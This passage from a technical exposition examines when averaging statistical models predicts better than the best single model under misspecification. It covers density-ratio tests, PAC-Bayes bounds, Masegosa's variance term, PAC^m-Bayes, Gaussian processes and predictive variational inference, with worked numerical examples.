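Stacking can improve on the best candidate only if some weighted average of the candidates does. As with the two weather forecasts, an average can have a lower loss than its members do on average and still have a higher loss than the best member. This can also happen with expected loss.

Suppose a coin is fair and the model class has two members, which give heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Their expected log losses are 0.693 and 1.204, which average 0.949. Averaging the two predictions with equal weights gives heads a probability of 0.7, for an expected loss of 0.780. This is lower than the average of the two losses, by Jensen's inequality, but higher than the loss of the member that predicts 0.5.

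In general,

ensemble loss − best member's loss = (average member loss − best member's loss) − Jensen gap

Averaging predicts better than the best single model when the Jensen gap, which comes from disagreement among the members, exceeds how much worse the average member is than the best one. For the coin, the average member is 0.255 nats worse than the best one and the Jensen gap is 0.168, so averaging does 0.087 nats worse than the best member. For the instrument with Q = N(0, 3), the average member is 1.5 nats worse than N(0, 1), but the Jensen gap is 2.307, so averaging does 0.807 nats better than N(0, 1).

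Bayes' rule targets the average loss of the individual models. Masegosa proves that a distribution over models that minimises this loss also minimises the loss of their averaged prediction if and only if no average predicts better than the best single model. An analyst therefore needs a way to tell whether any average does.

### The density-ratio test

Start with all the weight on the best member θ* and move a small share λ to another member θ. The expected log loss becomes

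f(λ) = E0[ −log( (1 − λ) p_θ*(X) + λ p_θ(X) ) ]

where E0 is the average over data X from P0. Differentiating at λ = 0 gives

f′(0) = 1 − R(θ), where R(θ) = E0[ p_θ(X) / p_θ*(X) ]

If the expected density ratio R(θ) exceeds 1, the slope at λ = 0 is negative, so a small enough weight on θ lowers the loss and with it the KL divergence from P0. If R(θ) is at most 1, the loss f starts out flat or rising. It cannot decrease later because f is convex (−log is convex and the mixed density is linear in λ), so no weight on θ helps.

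It is enough to check the members one at a time. For any mixing distribution Q, the average of R(θ) over Q is E0[ p_Q(X) / p_θ*(X) ]. If R(θ) ≤ 1 for every θ, this average is also at most 1, and Jensen's inequality gives

E0[ log( p_Q(X) / p_θ*(X) ) ] ≤ log E0[ p_Q(X) / p_θ*(X) ] ≤ 0

The left-hand side is the improvement of P_Q over the best member, so no average predicts better than that member. By the same argument, no average in other cases can gain more than the logarithm of the largest R(θ).

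Poor models can be useful because the ratio has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero. A member with a weight of 1% adds at most 0.01 nats to the loss on any observation, however badly it predicts, because 99% of the weight is still on θ*. If it gives an observation 1,000 times the density that θ* does, it reduces the loss there by 2.4 nats. This is why stacking the instrument's three candidates gave weights of 29% each to N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), although each has an expected loss 2 nats above that of N(0, 1).

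In *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) call the inequality R(θ) ≤ 1 for all θ the central condition at rate 1. The condition at another rate raises the ratio inside the expectation to that power, which gives the density-ratio condition behind SafeBayes. Van Erven and colleagues prove that, if a best member exists, the condition at rate 1 holds exactly when no average predicts better than that member under log loss. They trace the result to Li's 1999 doctoral thesis and to Barron.

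The condition also affects how quickly one can learn which candidate is best. With finitely many candidates and a bounded loss, if the condition holds at some positive rate, the candidate with the lowest loss on n data points comes within order 1/n of the best one. Van Erven and colleagues discuss an example by Audibert, for squared error, in which the condition holds at no positive rate because an average beats the best candidate. Picking a single candidate there gives an excess loss of order 1/√n, while a weighted average achieves 1/n in expectation.

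The coins flipped twice pass the test easily. Measured against the best member, θ = 0.5, the expected ratio is

R(θ) = 1.36 − 1.44 θ(1 − θ)

This ratio equals 1 at θ = 0.5 and is larger everywhere else, so adding any other coin to the 0.5 coin improves prediction if the added weight is small enough. The test does not measure how large the improvement is. Adding only the 0.8 coin gains at most 0.008 nats, at a weight of about 13%, whereas an even split between 0.2 and 0.8 gains the full 0.066 nats. The largest ratio, 1.36, gives an upper limit on the gain of log 1.36, or 0.307 nats, well above both gains.

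If two members of the class tie for the lowest loss but make different predictions, averaging their predictions always gives a lower loss than either alone, because their average loss equals the lowest loss and the Jensen gap is positive. If the central condition holds, the best prediction in the class is unique, so such a tie cannot occur.

### Classes that are closed under averaging

A free categorical distribution can assign any probabilities to K outcomes, as long as they sum to 1. An average of such distributions is another one of the same kind, so it is already in the model and cannot predict better than the best member. The best member is P0 itself, and R(θ) is the sum of p_θ(k) over all outcomes k, which is 1 for every θ. A single coin flip with an unrestricted bias is the case K = 2.

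A model class can be closed under averaging and still be misspecified. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the class contains every distribution that gives the third outcome probability at most 1/2. The best member is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), at a KL divergence of 0.057 from the truth. For a member that gives the third outcome probability p, the expected ratio of its probability to the best member's, under the true distribution, is 2/3 + 2p/3. This never exceeds 1 because p is at most 1/2. Every average of members also gives the third outcome probability at most 1/2, so averaging cannot improve on the best member.

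A model class whose parameters form an interval need not contain the averages of its members. The instrument's θ, for example, can take any real value, but mixtures of the models in its class lie outside it. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that closure under averaging is a much stronger requirement than connectedness.

The class also does not need to be fully closed under averaging. Van Erven and colleagues describe the central condition as convexity on the side of the class that faces P0. The class can be non-convex elsewhere, as long as no average of its members is closer to P0 than θ* is.

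If the analyst lets the instrument's variance v vary, no average can predict better than the single model N(0, 4), but some averages match it. One fixes v = 1 and gives m the distribution N(0, 3). Lai, Linero and Yao (2026), in *Predictive variational inference*, point out this kind of ambiguity, where the same predictive spread can come from uncertainty about the mean or from the variance. The test cannot detect these matching averages because it only checks whether an average can predict better than the best single model.

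### The instrument again

When the instrument's readings come from N(0, 4), the ratio of N(θ, 1) to N(0, 1) at a reading x is exp(θx − θ²/2). Averaging over the readings gives

R(θ) = exp(3θ²/2)

This exceeds 1 for every θ other than 0. At θ = 1 it is already 4.48.

The table shows, in nats, how the two parts of the loss change as a normal Q centred at 0 widens.

| Variance of Q | Average member's loss above the best member's | Jensen gap | KL divergence of the average from P0 |
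|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.807 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.184 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.153 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.307 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.679 | 0.128 |
| 49 | 24.5 | 24.504 | 0.803 |

The best Q has variance 3, and Lai and colleagues use the same example to show that their method, which trains the averaged prediction directly, settles on this Q as data accumulate. Rougher choices also do well. Q = N(0, 1) removes about four fifths of the divergence, and any normal Q centred at 0 with a variance up to about 49 beats the best single member. Making Q too wide increases the loss less than making it too narrow, because log loss penalises surprising readings much more heavily than overly wide predictions.

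Averaging can help even when some models fail the test. If the readings are uniform between −3 and 3, R(θ) rises to about 5.3 at θ = 2.6, then falls below 1 beyond about θ = 4.5. Moving a little weight from N(0, 1) to N(2.6, 1) helps, but moving it to N(6, 1) does not, because no readings are near 6.

### A small spread around the best member

Computing R(θ) for every θ is often impractical. A simpler criterion applies only to small spreads around θ* and uses the curvature matrix A and the score-variance matrix B from the sandwich covariance.

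Let Q have mean θ* and a small covariance matrix Σ. Expand the density p_θ(x) to second order around θ*. The first-order term averages to zero because Q is centred at θ*, which leaves

p_Q(x) / p_θ*(x) ≈ 1 + ½ tr( Σ H(x) )

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the density at θ*, divided by the density. Differentiating the logarithm of the density twice and rearranging shows that H(x) is the outer product of the score with itself minus the second derivative of the log loss. Its average over P0 is therefore B − A. Since log(1 + u) is close to u when u is small, the expected log loss falls by approximately

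½ tr( Σ (B − A) )

The matrices A and B correspond to the two parts of the table above. Spreading the weight raises the average member loss by ½ tr(ΣA) and creates a Jensen gap of ½ tr(ΣB), which is half the variance of the members' log losses on an observation, averaged over P0. With a single parameter, a small spread helps if and only if B exceeds A. For the instrument, A = 1 and B = 4, so the predicted gain is 1.5 times the variance of Q. At a variance of 0.1, the predicted gain is 0.150 and the exact gain is 0.134. At a variance of 3, the predicted gain is 4.5 but the exact gain is only 0.807, so the formula cannot be used to choose how wide Q should be.

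In simple models, B > A means that the data vary more than the model allows. A Poisson model, for example, requires the variance of the counts to equal their mean. If the counts have mean μ, then at the best member A = 1/μ and B is the true variance divided by μ². B is therefore larger than A exactly when the true variance exceeds the mean, as it does for the negative binomial counts in Wang and Blei's simulation. A negative binomial distribution is an average of Poisson distributions whose rates follow a gamma distribution, so averaging Poisson models over their rates can reproduce the true distribution.

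With one parameter, this is also the condition under which the Bayesian credible interval is too narrow. An analyst can check the condition without knowing P0 by estimating both matrices from the data.

When a model has several parameters, B − A also shows which ones to spread. In the earlier example of Laplace data and the model N(m, v), A and B are equal for the mean, but B is 2.5 times A for the variance. Spreading v over a small range therefore lowers the loss, but by the same criterion spreading m does not. This fits the fact that a Laplace distribution is exactly an average of normal distributions with a common mean and exponentially distributed variances.

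Spreading the distribution over parameters in any of several directions may improve prediction. In a linear regression whose assumed noise variance is too small, for example, a small spread in any coefficient helps. Spreading a slope adds more variance at large inputs than at small ones, while spreading the intercept adds the same amount everywhere. If the real noise is constant, only spreading the intercept can add exactly the missing variance. In Masegosa's example of such a regression, the distribution learned to predict well has a high variance in the intercept.

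### When the model is too wide

If the readings come from N(0, 1/4), the expected ratio is exp(−3θ²/8), which is below 1 for every θ other than 0. No average of the models N(θ, 1) then improves on N(0, 1), because N(0, 1) is already too wide and averaging can only add spread. To predict better, the analyst has to use narrower models, for instance by letting the variance change.

The same thing happens with counts that vary less than a Poisson model allows. Suppose the count is the number of heads in m flips of a coin, with mean μ. Writing u = θ − μ, the expected ratio is

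R(θ) = (1 + u/m)^m × e^−u

Since (1 + u/m)^m never exceeds e^u, no average of Poisson distributions beats the best one.

Averaging can improve prediction even when the data's variance is below the model's. For example, an instrument might read exactly 0 in 96% of cases and 4 or −4 in 2% of cases each. The variance is 0.64, below the model's 1, so a small spread around θ* = 0 raises the loss. But the expected likelihood ratio at θ = 4 is about 60, and putting 2% of the weight on each of −4 and 4 and the rest on 0 lowers the expected log loss by 0.125 nats. The local criterion misses this gain because it only covers members close to θ*.

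Van Erven and colleagues show that no average of models predicts better than the best single one if the instrument's readings are subgaussian with σ² ≤ 1. This means that the average of exp(t(X − μ)) is at most exp(σ²t²/2) for every t, where μ is the mean reading. A normal distribution with variance σ² meets this bound with equality. By Hoeffding's lemma, readings that stay within an interval of length 2 satisfy it with σ² = 1, whatever their distribution. The instrument with occasional readings of ±4 does not satisfy it for any σ² ≤ 1, because those readings lie too far from the mean.

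Heavy tails are an extreme case. If the density of the readings falls off only as a power of distance, exp(θx) grows faster than the density shrinks, so R(θ) is infinite for every θ other than 0. Some average then predicts better than the best single model, even if the variance of the readings is far below 1, though the gain may be tiny. This happened in the earlier regression with Student's t noise, where the average put a very small weight on a line far from the data.

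### How many members an average needs

A Q such as N(0, 3) averages over infinitely many members, but a computer can often use only a few. In 1999, Li and Barron, in *Mixture Density Estimation*, showed that a few are enough to come close. For every k, some average of k members has a KL divergence from P0 that exceeds that of any chosen average P_Q by at most

γ c² / k

The constant c² depends on P0 and Q, and γ depends on how much the members' densities can differ. P0 need not be an average of members, but if it is an average of M members, c² is at most M. The rate 1/k does not depend on the number of parameters.

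The proof builds the average one member at a time. It starts with the best single member. At each later step it multiplies all existing weights by 1 − α, gives the remaining weight α to a new member, and picks the α and θ that bring the average closest to P0. Let D_k be the excess divergence after k steps. Li and Barron show that

D_k ≤ (1 − α) D_(k−1) + α² C

for a constant C. Using α = 2/k from the second step on gives D_k ≤ 4C/k by induction. When α is small, the best member to add is the one with the largest expected density ratio against the current average, so each step repeats the density-ratio test with that average in place of θ*. An average is optimal exactly when no member has an expected ratio above 1 against it.

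An average typically predicts much better than the bound guarantees. If the instrument's readings and the centres θ all stay within an interval of length 10, the densities of two members at the same reading can differ by a factor of up to e^50, which makes γ about 206. For normal densities, the logarithm of this factor grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The bound drops below 1 nat only with more than 200 members, and needs even more if c² is large. Yet an average of just the three candidates at −2, 0 and 2 comes within 0.05 nats of P0.

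Javeed and colleagues give an example in which the true distribution, P0, is not an average of members. P0 is a skewed mixture of a Student's t-distribution and two normal distributions, and the members are normal distributions with standard deviation 0.3 and centres on a grid of 100 points between −5 and 5. No average of the members can reproduce the heavy tails of the t-distribution, but the best average has a KL divergence of only about 0.02 from P0. The best single member is more than 14 nats away, because the data's variance is about 33 times each member's.

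With real data, the analyst also has to estimate the average. In Li and Barron's bound, the approximation error shrinks like 1/k for an average of k members, while the estimation error grows like k log(n)/n for n observations. Choosing k of order √n balances the two and gives an excess loss of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The greedy procedure achieves this bound if it maximises the likelihood at each step, which only requires fitting a two-part mixture with one part fixed. Its main weakness is that poor early choices can take many steps to lose their weight, so Li and Barron recommend readjusting the weights along the way. *Risk bounds for mixture density estimation* (2005) removes the logarithmic factor when the densities are bounded, and its bound on the estimation error does not depend on the number of members.

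Estimation is faster if the members are fixed in advance and P0 is one of their averages. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) constructs an estimator whose expected KL divergence is at most 11,000,000 M/n for M known densities and n observations. The order M/n is the best possible. However, the bound falls below 1 nat only after 11 million observations per density, so the result establishes the rate but gives little information about any particular sample.

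### A best average that no distribution attains

Sometimes averages can come as close as one likes to an optimum without reaching it. In an example by Javeed and colleagues, an observation is 1, 2 or 3, and the parameter θ lies strictly between −1 and 1. The members give the three outcomes the probabilities

(3 − θ² + θ)/8, (3 − θ² − θ)/8 and (1 + θ²)/4

The true probabilities are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The averaged prediction depends on Q only through the means of θ and θ², because only θ and θ² appear in the formulas. The averaged probability of the third outcome is (1 + mean of θ²)/4, which is below 1/2 because θ² is below 1.

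The best prediction that averages can approach is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the same as that of the best member of the restricted class discussed earlier. An average equals it only if θ has mean 0 and mean square 1 under Q. The only Q that meets both conditions puts half its weight on −1 and half on 1, and neither value is in the parameter space. The limit is optimal by the density-ratio test, because the expected ratio of any average to it is 5/6 plus one sixth of the mean of θ², and this sum is always below 1.

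| Mixing distribution | Averaged probability of outcome 3 | KL divergence from P0 |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on θ = 0 | 0.250 | 0.384 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.333 | 0.231 |
| All weight on one θ, approaching 1 or −1 | approaches 0.5 | approaches 0.105 |
| Half uniform within 0.1 of each endpoint | 0.476 | 0.074 |
| Half uniform within 0.01 of each endpoint | 0.498 | 0.058 |
| Limit, not attained | 0.5 | 0.057 |

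No best single member exists here either, but the limit of the averages is better than the limit of the single members by (1/6) log(4/3), or 0.048 nats. Near θ = 1, a single member gives outcome 1 three times the probability of outcome 2, although the two outcomes are equally likely. Near θ = −1 the error is reversed, so averaging members from near both values cancels it.

Javeed and colleagues prove that the predictions converge to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) along any sequence of mixing distributions Q whose loss approaches the optimum. The weight on any range of θ that stays a fixed distance from both endpoints goes to zero, so the Qs have no limit on the original parameter space. An analyst who tracked only the distribution over θ might conclude that the procedure was failing even though its predictions were converging.

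Adding −1 and 1 to the parameter space makes the optimum attainable, but the optimal Q then puts all its weight on two points and has an infinite KL divergence from any continuous prior. Spreading that weight over strips of width δ next to the endpoints reduces the divergence from a uniform prior to log(1/δ) and leaves an excess loss of about δ/6. Halving the excess therefore adds 0.69 nats of divergence. When ρ is large, no Q within KL divergence ρ of the uniform prior can have an excess much below e^−ρ/(3e). If ρ instead limits the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in density, the smallest possible excess shrinks only in proportion to 1/ρ. Any method that penalises distance from the prior will leave some weight away from the endpoints, and how much depends on the strength and form of the penalty.

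## Variational methods that train the averaged prediction

The best mixing distribution depends on P0, which an analyst knows only through a sample. Ordinary variational inference minimises the average member loss on this sample plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Several methods keep the penalty but replace the average member loss with the ensemble loss, or with something closer to it. Some of them draw on PAC-Bayes theory, which also gives another account of what Bayes' rule minimises.

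### Bayes' rule as the minimiser of a bound

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper bound on the expected loss on new data that holds with high probability for all mixing distributions Q at once. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In the version that Masegosa uses, every Q satisfies the following, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw of the data:

E_Q[ L(θ) ] ≤ E_Q[ L_n(θ) ] + ( KL(Q ‖ Π) + log(1/ξ) + ψ ) / (cn)

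Here c is a positive constant that the analyst fixes in advance, and ψ depends on P0, the prior, c and n, but not on Q.

For any function f of the parameter, the average of f over Q is at most KL(Q ‖ Π) plus the logarithm of the prior average of e^f. The proof applies this inequality to f(θ) = cn(L(θ) − L_n(θ)). The prior average of e^f is then random because it depends on the data, and by Markov's inequality it is more than 1/ξ times its expected value with probability at most ξ. The logarithm of that expected value is ψ. This prior average does not depend on Q, so the guarantee covers all Q simultaneously, and the analyst can choose Q after seeing the data.

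On the right-hand side, only the average member loss and the KL term depend on Q. The Bayesian posterior minimises their sum when c = 1, a connection that Germain and colleagues made in 2016. For any other c, the tempered posterior with learning rate c minimises the sum.

The bound can be loose for two reasons, the first of which is that ψ can be large. For the instrument with c = 1 and a prior spread evenly over centres between −3 and 3, ψ/n stays between 1.2 and 4.8 nats for any number of readings. With a standard normal prior, ψ is infinite from the second reading on. The bound then guarantees nothing, but its minimiser is still the posterior.

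The second reason affects the choice of Q. The bound limits the average loss of the individual members, but the analyst predicts with their average, whose loss is lower by the Jensen gap. For the instrument, the bound therefore favours putting all the weight on θ = 0 over Q = N(0, 3), although averaging with N(0, 3) reproduces P0. More data strengthen this tendency. Masegosa's geometric explanation is that the average member loss is linear in Q, whereas the ensemble loss is convex and can have its minimum at a Q that spreads its weight over several parameter values.

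### Masegosa's variance term

Masegosa's remedy is to subtract an estimate of the Jensen gap from the bound. Let p be the density that a member gives to an observation x, and let μ be the average of p over Q. Taylor's theorem gives

log p = log μ + (p − μ)/μ − (p − μ)²/(2g²)

for some number g between p and μ. Averaging over Q removes the middle term. Replacing g by M(x), the largest density that any member gives to x, makes the last term smaller in size, so

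ensemble loss ≤ average member loss − V(Q), where V(Q) = E0[ Var_Q(p_θ(X)) / (2 M(X)²) ]

The variance term V(Q) is zero when the members agree and grows as they disagree. Applying a PAC-Bayes argument to pairs of members drawn from Q gives an objective equal to the average member loss on the data, minus the estimated variance term, plus KL(Q ‖ Π)/n. Masegosa uses the name PAC²-variational learning for minimising this objective over a convenient family of distributions.

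For the two weather forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 on a rainy day, the Jensen gap is 0.511, of which the variance term recovers 0.099. Masegosa also uses Liao and Berg's sharper inequality, which recovers 0.212, but no PAC-Bayes bound exists for that version.

Both corrections are bounded. A density divided by M(x) lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4 and V(Q) is at most 1/8 of a nat. By a similar argument, the sharper correction stays below 1 nat. The Jensen gap of the instrument's best Q is 2.307 nats, which is larger than either correction can be.

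For the instrument, a single member always minimises the bound with the plain variance term, whatever the distribution of the readings. The normal density divided by its peak changes by at most 0.607 per unit of θ, so its variance over Q is at most 0.368 times the variance of θ, and V(Q) is at most 0.184 times that variance. Spreading θ raises the average member loss by 0.5 times the variance of θ, which is more than V(Q) can offset. Masegosa proves that the distribution minimising the expected version of the new bound predicts at least as well as the best single member, but leaves open when it predicts strictly better. For the instrument it does not, even though the misspecification is non-trivial.

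Masegosa's experiments nevertheless show gains on a very similar problem. The model is a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1, the real noise has standard deviation 5, and there are 100 training points. (The paper gives 5 as the variance, but its reported losses fit only a standard deviation of 5.) The test log loss was 13.09 for the exact Bayesian posterior, 10.56 for the PAC² objective and 7.89 for the sharper version, all far above the 3.03 of the true distribution. The gains probably come from a shortcut in the regression algorithm, which replaces M(x) with the larger of two sampled members' densities, plus a small margin. This keeps the correction active for observations that every sampled line fits badly, where dividing by the true maximum would make it vanish.

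### Ensembles and images

The same objective can train a set of E networks, with Q putting equal weight on each. The KL divergence from a continuous prior to such a Q is infinite, so Masegosa defines the prior over the numbers a computer can represent at a fixed precision. The variance term pushes the networks apart. Without it, the objective splits into a separate sum for each network, and E copies of one network minimise it.

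To isolate this effect, Masegosa started all networks in an ensemble from the same parameters and trained them on the same batches, so they would have stayed identical without the variance term. Each network had a single hidden layer of 20 units. The data were Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing, and CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object and which Masegosa converted to greyscale. The networks were trained either to classify images or to predict the lower half of an image from the upper half. The baseline was the single network with the highest posterior density.

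The ensembles of three networks with the sharper variance term did best:

| Task | Single network | Three networks | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, classification (nats per image) | 0.424 | 0.348 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, classification (nats per image) | 1.835 | 1.759 | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, lower half, black-and-white pixels | 107 | 91 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, lower half, black-and-white pixels | 306 | 253 | 17% |

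The variational versions gave mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST classification, ordinary variational inference had a log loss of 0.360 per image, the plain PAC² objective 0.361 and the sharper one 0.356, so the plain variance term did not help. On CIFAR-10 classification, no variational method beat the single network, and the PAC² objective was worse, at 1.869. Masegosa attributes this to a poor prior or a variational family that is too simple. Either problem would also hurt ordinary variational inference, which failed here too, so the CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about the variance term itself, though they do show that changing the loss cannot make up for a poor Q.

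In another version of the image task, the model assumed normal noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 for each pixel. The single network's log loss on Fashion-MNIST then exceeded 1,000 nats per predicted pixel. When a model is this badly wrong, any method that widens the predictions can easily improve on it.

### Does Bayes need a perfect model?

Masegosa concludes in the abstract that Bayesian learning gives the best predictions only if the model class is "perfectly specified". This is too strong, because the paper's lemma on when the two losses share a minimiser also covers trivial misspecification. Masegosa states in an appendix that, in this case, minimising the average member loss gives predictions as good as those from minimising the new bound.

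The instrument with true variance 1/4 is such a case, since its posterior converges to N(0, 1) and no mixing distribution does better. The claim is correct for unlimited data if we replace "perfectly specified" with "at most trivially misspecified". With few readings, small differences remain either way.

### Taking the logarithm after the average

Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, approach the ensemble loss by sampling. They draw m members independently from Q, average their densities for an observation, and take the logarithm of that average. The objective is

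−(1/n) Σ_i E[ log( (1/m) Σ_j p_θj(x_i) ) ] + KL(Q ‖ Π)/(βn)

where the expectation is over the draws θ_1, …, θ_m and β sets the strength of the prior. With m = 1, the first term is the average member loss, and with β = 1 as well the minimiser is the Bayesian posterior. As m grows, the first term falls towards the ensemble loss. It never rises, because an average of m densities is also the average of the m averages that leave one density out, and Jensen's inequality applies to those.

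For the two equally weighted weather forecasts, the expected loss is 1.204 with one draw, 0.949 with two, 0.849 with three and 0.729 with ten. The ensemble loss is 0.693.

The number of draws needed depends on how badly the model fits. When Q has a small spread, averaging m draws divides the variance of the density by m, so the m-sample loss misses a fraction 1/m of the Jensen gap. A small spread therefore lowers the expected m-sample loss only if (1 − 1/m)B exceeds A, where B is the score variance and A is the curvature. For the instrument, B is four times A, so two draws are enough. For counts whose variance is 1.5 times their mean, B is 1.5 times A, so at least four draws are needed.

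Training the averaged prediction changes one line of code in an ordinary variational inference program. The ordinary program computes the log density of each observation under each sampled member, then averages over members and observations. The new program exponentiates these log densities, averages them over members for each observation and takes the logarithm, then averages over observations. The data, network, variational family and penalty stay the same.

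Morningstar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model N(θ, 1) and data from two clusters. The clusters have standard deviation 2, their centres are 8 apart, and they contain 30% and 70% of the probability. The prior is N(0, 81), and each method uses five observations. The table gives each prediction's KL divergence from the true distribution in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats).

| Quantity minimised | KL divergence, bits |
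|---|---|
| Average member loss on the data (maximum likelihood) | 12 |
| Average member loss on the data plus prior penalty (the ELBO) | 9.6 |
| Expected average member loss (unlimited data) | 10.0 |
| Ensemble loss on the data | 0.5 |
| Ensemble loss on the data plus prior penalty (PAC^m, m unlimited) | 0.38 |
| Expected ensemble loss (unlimited data) | 0 |

The ELBO does slightly better with five observations than with unlimited data because the posterior still adds 0.2 to the predicted variance, which helps a model that is much too narrow. The last row is zero because this is convex recovery, and a Q with two normal humps of variance 3 reproduces the clusters exactly.

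The toy example also depends on the sample containing points from both clusters. About one in six samples of five points comes entirely from one cluster, and the other cluster then cannot be learned from the sample under any objective.

In three larger tests, Morningstar and colleagues trained a small neural network on 10,000 points. The model assumed normal noise of fixed variance, and the variational family was a single normal distribution over the weights. The table gives KL divergences from the true distribution.

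| True data | ELBO | Masegosa's sharper objective | PAC^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve, more noise than the model assumes | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Sine curve, noise that varies with the input | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Two separate branches | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

The last row is surprising because Q has one peak but the predictions have two. A network's output is a complicated function of its weights, so a distribution over weights with one peak can produce two groups of curves. Making Q a mixture of two normal distributions hardly changed the ELBO's result (14.19), so the problem was not too simple an approximation to the posterior. When the model had two branches, all three objectives came close to the truth, with divergences of 0.017, 0.07 and 0.007.

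In image completion, PAC^m generally matched or beat Masegosa's objective, but its performance levelled off or fell when m approached the number of images in a training batch. In classification, where Morningstar and colleagues expected the categorical model to be roughly right, all the methods reached similar accuracy, but those that targeted the averaged prediction did so with a smaller KL divergence from the prior.

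### Gaussian processes

Researchers working on Gaussian processes reached similar objectives in a different way. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Exact computation needs matrices that grow with the number of observations. Sparse versions therefore summarise the function by its values at a much smaller set of inputs, called inducing points, and learn a distribution Q over those values.

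Suppose the model adds normal noise of variance σ² to the function, and Q gives the function's value at some input a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. For an observed outcome x, the two losses are

average member loss = ½ log(2πσ²) + ( (x − μ)² + v ) / (2σ²)

ensemble loss = ½ log(2π(σ² + v)) + (x − μ)² / (2(σ² + v))

The average loss always rises with v, but the ensemble loss falls with v when the squared error (x − μ)² exceeds σ² + v. Training on the ensemble loss therefore uses uncertainty about the function to cover prediction errors. Ordinary variational training can also raise σ², but that widens the predictions equally at every input, whereas v can differ from input to input.

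Sheth and Khardon use the term direct loss minimisation for training on the same loss that will be used to evaluate the predictions. Kock, Sisson and colleagues (2026) review the development of this line of work in *Predictive variational inference for flexible regression models*. Jankowiak and colleagues (2020) treated the predictive distribution of a sparse Gaussian process as a parametric model and fitted it with a regularised log loss. For Gaussian processes stacked in layers, they replaced the continuous average with a finite mixture whose points and weights they also trained. Sheth and Khardon (2020) proved risk bounds for a smoothed version of the log loss, and Wei and colleagues (2021) worked on estimating its gradients.

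### Other scoring rules

The methods so far all use log loss, which needs a density and is sensitive to outliers. Lai and colleagues' predictive variational inference allows any proper scoring rule. It applies the rule to the averaged prediction for each observation and optimises Q within a parametric family. The family is often a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution.

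Besides log loss, Lai and colleagues work out three scores. The quadratic score suits outcomes that fall into categories. The interval score adds the width of a prediction interval to a penalty for observations outside it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a simulated outcome Y with the observed x through

E|Y − x| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

where Y′ is a second, independent simulation. The CRPS requires only simulated outcomes, so it works for simulators whose density nobody can compute.

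The choice of score affects behaviour at finite sample sizes. In a regression with 1,000 observations, Lai and colleagues found that, of the scores they compared, only the interval score gave prediction intervals with the right coverage when used for training. The interval score was also the most robust when 4% of the training points were outliers, but the CRPS was more robust at 16%.

The objective can also include a regulariser with strength λ, the KL divergence from Q to either the prior or the Bayesian posterior. The divergence to the posterior equals the negative ELBO up to a constant, so using it combines the new objective with ordinary variational inference. At λ = 0 the objective depends only on the predictions. With the posterior regulariser, Q approaches the posterior as λ grows.

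The two regularisers behave differently as data accumulate. The prior penalty is a fixed cost that many observations eventually outweigh. The divergence to the posterior contains the average member loss of every observation, so it grows as fast as the data term does and, for a fixed λ, its influence never fades. For the instrument with log loss and a normal Q, the variance of the prediction then converges to the positive solution v of

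λv² + v − 4 = 0

This gives 3.85 for λ = 0.01, 3.06 for λ = 0.1 and 1.56 for λ = 1, while the true value is 4. For λ ≥ 3, Q collapses to a single member. λ has to shrink as n grows to give the best prediction in large samples.

Lai and colleagues prove consistency for the prior regulariser. If a single setting of the variational parameters gives the best expected score, and the score satisfies regularity conditions, the learned setting converges to it. Under further smoothness conditions, the error is approximately normal and shrinks like 1/√n. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only to the best prediction within the chosen family of Q, which may not be the best average overall.

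When the model is correct, Q shrinks to a point, but slowly. Suppose the instrument's readings really come from N(θ, 1) and the analyst trains a normal Q on log loss without a regulariser. The best variance for Q is the sample variance minus 1, or zero if that is negative. With 10,000 readings, the sample variance is typically off by about 0.014. It exceeds 1 in about half of all samples, and in those Q keeps a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the Bayesian posterior.

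### Leftover spread as a diagnostic

If Q stays wide when there are plenty of data, the model is probably wrong, and the parameters whose distributions stay wide suggest where. Lai and colleagues regard this as a check that ordinary posteriors cannot provide, because those narrow as data accumulate even when the model is wrong. They interpret the learned Q as the distribution of a parameter that varies across observations, though they do not estimate its value for each one.

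They tried this on the voter turnout records of 68,643 respondents to a US survey after the 2000 presidential election. In a model where income had the same effect in every state, Q was wider for Alaska and Kentucky than for the other states they examined. When they let the effect vary by state, these two had different slopes. On synthetic turnout data, Q stayed wide for three incomplete models and became narrow for the correct one, while ordinary variational inference gave narrow distributions for all four.

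A wide Q can be a sign that the model is wrong, but a narrow Q does not establish that it is right. For the instrument with true variance 1/4, Q collapses to a point although no member of the model fits. Even a wide Q can mislead if the variance is also free to vary, because the regulariser, not the data, then determines whether the spread goes to the centre or to the variance.

In one application, the spread of Q is the scientific result. Cryo-electron microscopy produces two-dimensional images of protein molecules, each frozen in a different shape. The protein HSP90 has two chains that open and close, and θ is the size of the opening. Lai and colleagues simulated noisy images from a population of openings with two peaks and trained a normalizing flow with the CRPS. With 10,000 images and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.13, the flow recovered both peaks. The Bayesian posterior, which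 assumes one opening size for all images, concentrated almost at a single point. The method used the same simulator that generated the images, so an average of members could match them exactly. With real images, errors in the simulator would also distort Q.

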